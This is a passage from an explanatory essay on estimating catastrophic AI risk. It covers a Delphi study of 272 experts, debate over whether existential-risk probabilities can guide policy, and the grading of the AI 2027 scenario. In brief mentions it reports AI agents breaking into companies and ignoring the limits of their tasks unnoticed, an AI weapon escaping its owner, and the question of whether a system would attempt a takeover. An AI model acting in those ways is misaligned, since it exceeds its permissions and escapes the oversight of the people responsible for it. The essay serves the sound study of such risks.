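Experts' time is expensive, so language models simulating experts supplied most of the other estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The simulated experts closely matched the real ones on the chance of success, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk widened as the exercises got harder. The simulated experts were also more certain of their answers, but similar models can share a mistake and still agree with each other, so this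 doesn't show that they were more accurate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that specialists can say which ones are wrong, which nobody can do with a label such as "high risk". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes their work as one of only a few studies that provide a method for such models.

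The numbers are also only partly relevant to Steinhardt's cyberattack story, because they measure yearly economic damage from deliberate attacks. Past crimes give some idea of how often those happen, but not of how often an AI weapon would escape its owner or whether people could recover if most of the world's devices failed together.

### What 272 experts expect

When nobody has data, researchers can ask many experts. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. The results appeared in June 2026.

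For each type of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which companies and governments carry on as before, and once for a future in which they take practical, affordable precautions. These are the average chances they gave of a catastrophic outcome within five years:

| Type of risk | Carrying on as before | With practical precautions |
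|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With precautions, the estimated likelihood of the competition scenario fell the most in proportion, by more than half. If the experts are right, the harm from an AI race is easier to prevent than the harm from deliberate attacks. But the study didn't specify which precautions, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few extra safety tests. It also didn't cover whether anyone was likely to take these precautions.

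A catastrophe in this study is a much smaller event than in Steinhardt's stories. The threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack ten times as expensive as NotPetya would just about qualify without killing anyone. Very serious damage to something like democracy would also qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* began by reporting a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions" and mentioned the financial threshold only further down, so its first sentence made the result sound more frightening than the experts' estimate.

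The percentages can't be added up either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks are probably linked and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps a terrorist make a virus belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and also under competition if its developer rushed its release.

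The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters. Some volunteered, and people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it. Only the participants who knew a risk best rated it, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from the choice of experts.

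For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. This interval only describes how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. It would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same way.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Estimates of the overall danger vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate the figure.

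Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar events, as car insurers do with accidents. But no AI has ever wiped out a species or taken over a country, so there are no similar enough events to count.

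Another way to estimate a scenario's probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. No comparable theory exists for how AI will develop or how governments will react to it.

The remaining option is to rely on personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

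Narayanan and Kapoor show that past success, the usual reason for trusting a forecaster, is not a good reason to trust their estimates for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

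Exaggerating a small risk barely hurts a forecaster's score. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, a forecaster who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points. One who gives 60% to something that does happen loses 0.16, or 1,600 times as much. So forecasters' records depend mainly on ordinary questions about elections and prices, and even an excellent record is little evidence that somebody can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

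Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can still be useful for policy, even for rare events in systems that no physical theory describes. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so this is partly a defense of the site's business. Hickman argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well, and that they work best alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. The accountability argument is convincing for progress over the next year or two, but it doesn't answer the objection about rare events, since nobody can build up a record of predicting extinction.

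A stronger reply is that governments have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in cold weather. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate a probability, but managers still had to decide whether to launch, and the rough judgment of people who knew the shuttle was the best information available. For AI, too, the best information available is the rough judgment of people who know the technology.

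The comparison is imperfect because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, while nobody has seen an early version of human extinction. The essay treats this as a difference of degree. But there is now similar evidence for the individual steps. AI agents have broken into companies and ignored the limits of their tasks, and their developers took days or months to notice.

How exact a probability needs to be depends on the decision. A commenter on a post by Marcus says that people care about the chance of doom mainly because it affects what they would give up to reduce it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth the money if that chance is above 0.2%. Someone who believes 1% and someone who believes 20% should both pay for it, without first settling their disagreement. But if the plausible range runs from 0.001%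 to 1%, whether the measure is worth buying depends on the estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

They also make a political argument, which better forecasts wouldn't answer. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Their example is a ban on releasing open-weight models, which would hurt many companies and researchers to guard against a danger those people may not believe in. "Our forecasters say 3%" is a poor reason to give them. That forecast is an equally poor reason to tell the public that people are safe, because a confident claim that the risk is negligible also needs evidence.

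Their argument is strongest against a single probability for the end of the world and much weaker against estimates of particular steps in a scenario. A government can find out how long hospitals take to install a security update, or how often a model attacks the wrong target in a test. It can use those numbers to choose between precautions without agreeing on an overall probability.

### Checking a scenario against events

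Readers can compare a dated scenario with what happened, which they can't do with a bare probability. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026, did this for the first year of the AI 2027 scenario. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, taking all the measurable predictions together.

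Suppose the scenario had a test score rising from 40 to 60 in a year, but the score rose only to 53. That is 13 of the 20 predicted points, or 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that speed, an event that the scenario places two years after its start would come after about three years and one month. But the pace could change. In the scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that some of this has begun.

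Even a measurable prediction can be hard to grade. One prediction in the AI Futures Project's scenario concerned how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, and the project says it badly wants better data on this. After the project published the scenario, METR released a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and the project concluded that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. By late 2025, the speed-up had reached about the level the project had originally estimated for the start of the year.

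The prediction overestimated the starting point, which makes progress since then look slower than it was. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI saves researchers 10% of their time and will save 20% a year later. If it really saves 2% at first and 10% after a year, the saving has grown by eight percentage points, but anyone who measures from the forecaster's starting point will see no improvement.

Readers can check some parts of a forecast without waiting. AI 2027's dates came partly from a model of how fast AI's time horizon grows. In one of the two main versions, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take

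4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

in total, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks that take people 15 minutes or 15 seconds. The model switched to another method before it reached that point, but the example shows how much a date can depend on one assumption, here the 10%. The AI Futures Project published a substantially revised model in December 2025.

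A poor grade also doesn't mean that a scenario was badly made, because detail makes any forecast less likely to come true. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. A fair comparison is therefore with other equally specific forecasts.

Accurate forecasts for the early years wouldn't settle the argument about danger either, since a skeptic could predict every 2025 test score correctly and remain just as skeptical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because some of them think the tests measure very little of what matters.

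The most important claims are the hardest to grade. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The grading mainly covers the first step in the scenario, whether and when a sufficiently capable system will exist. A test score from 2025 provides little evidence about whether such a system would attempt a takeover or whether people could stop it, which are later steps.
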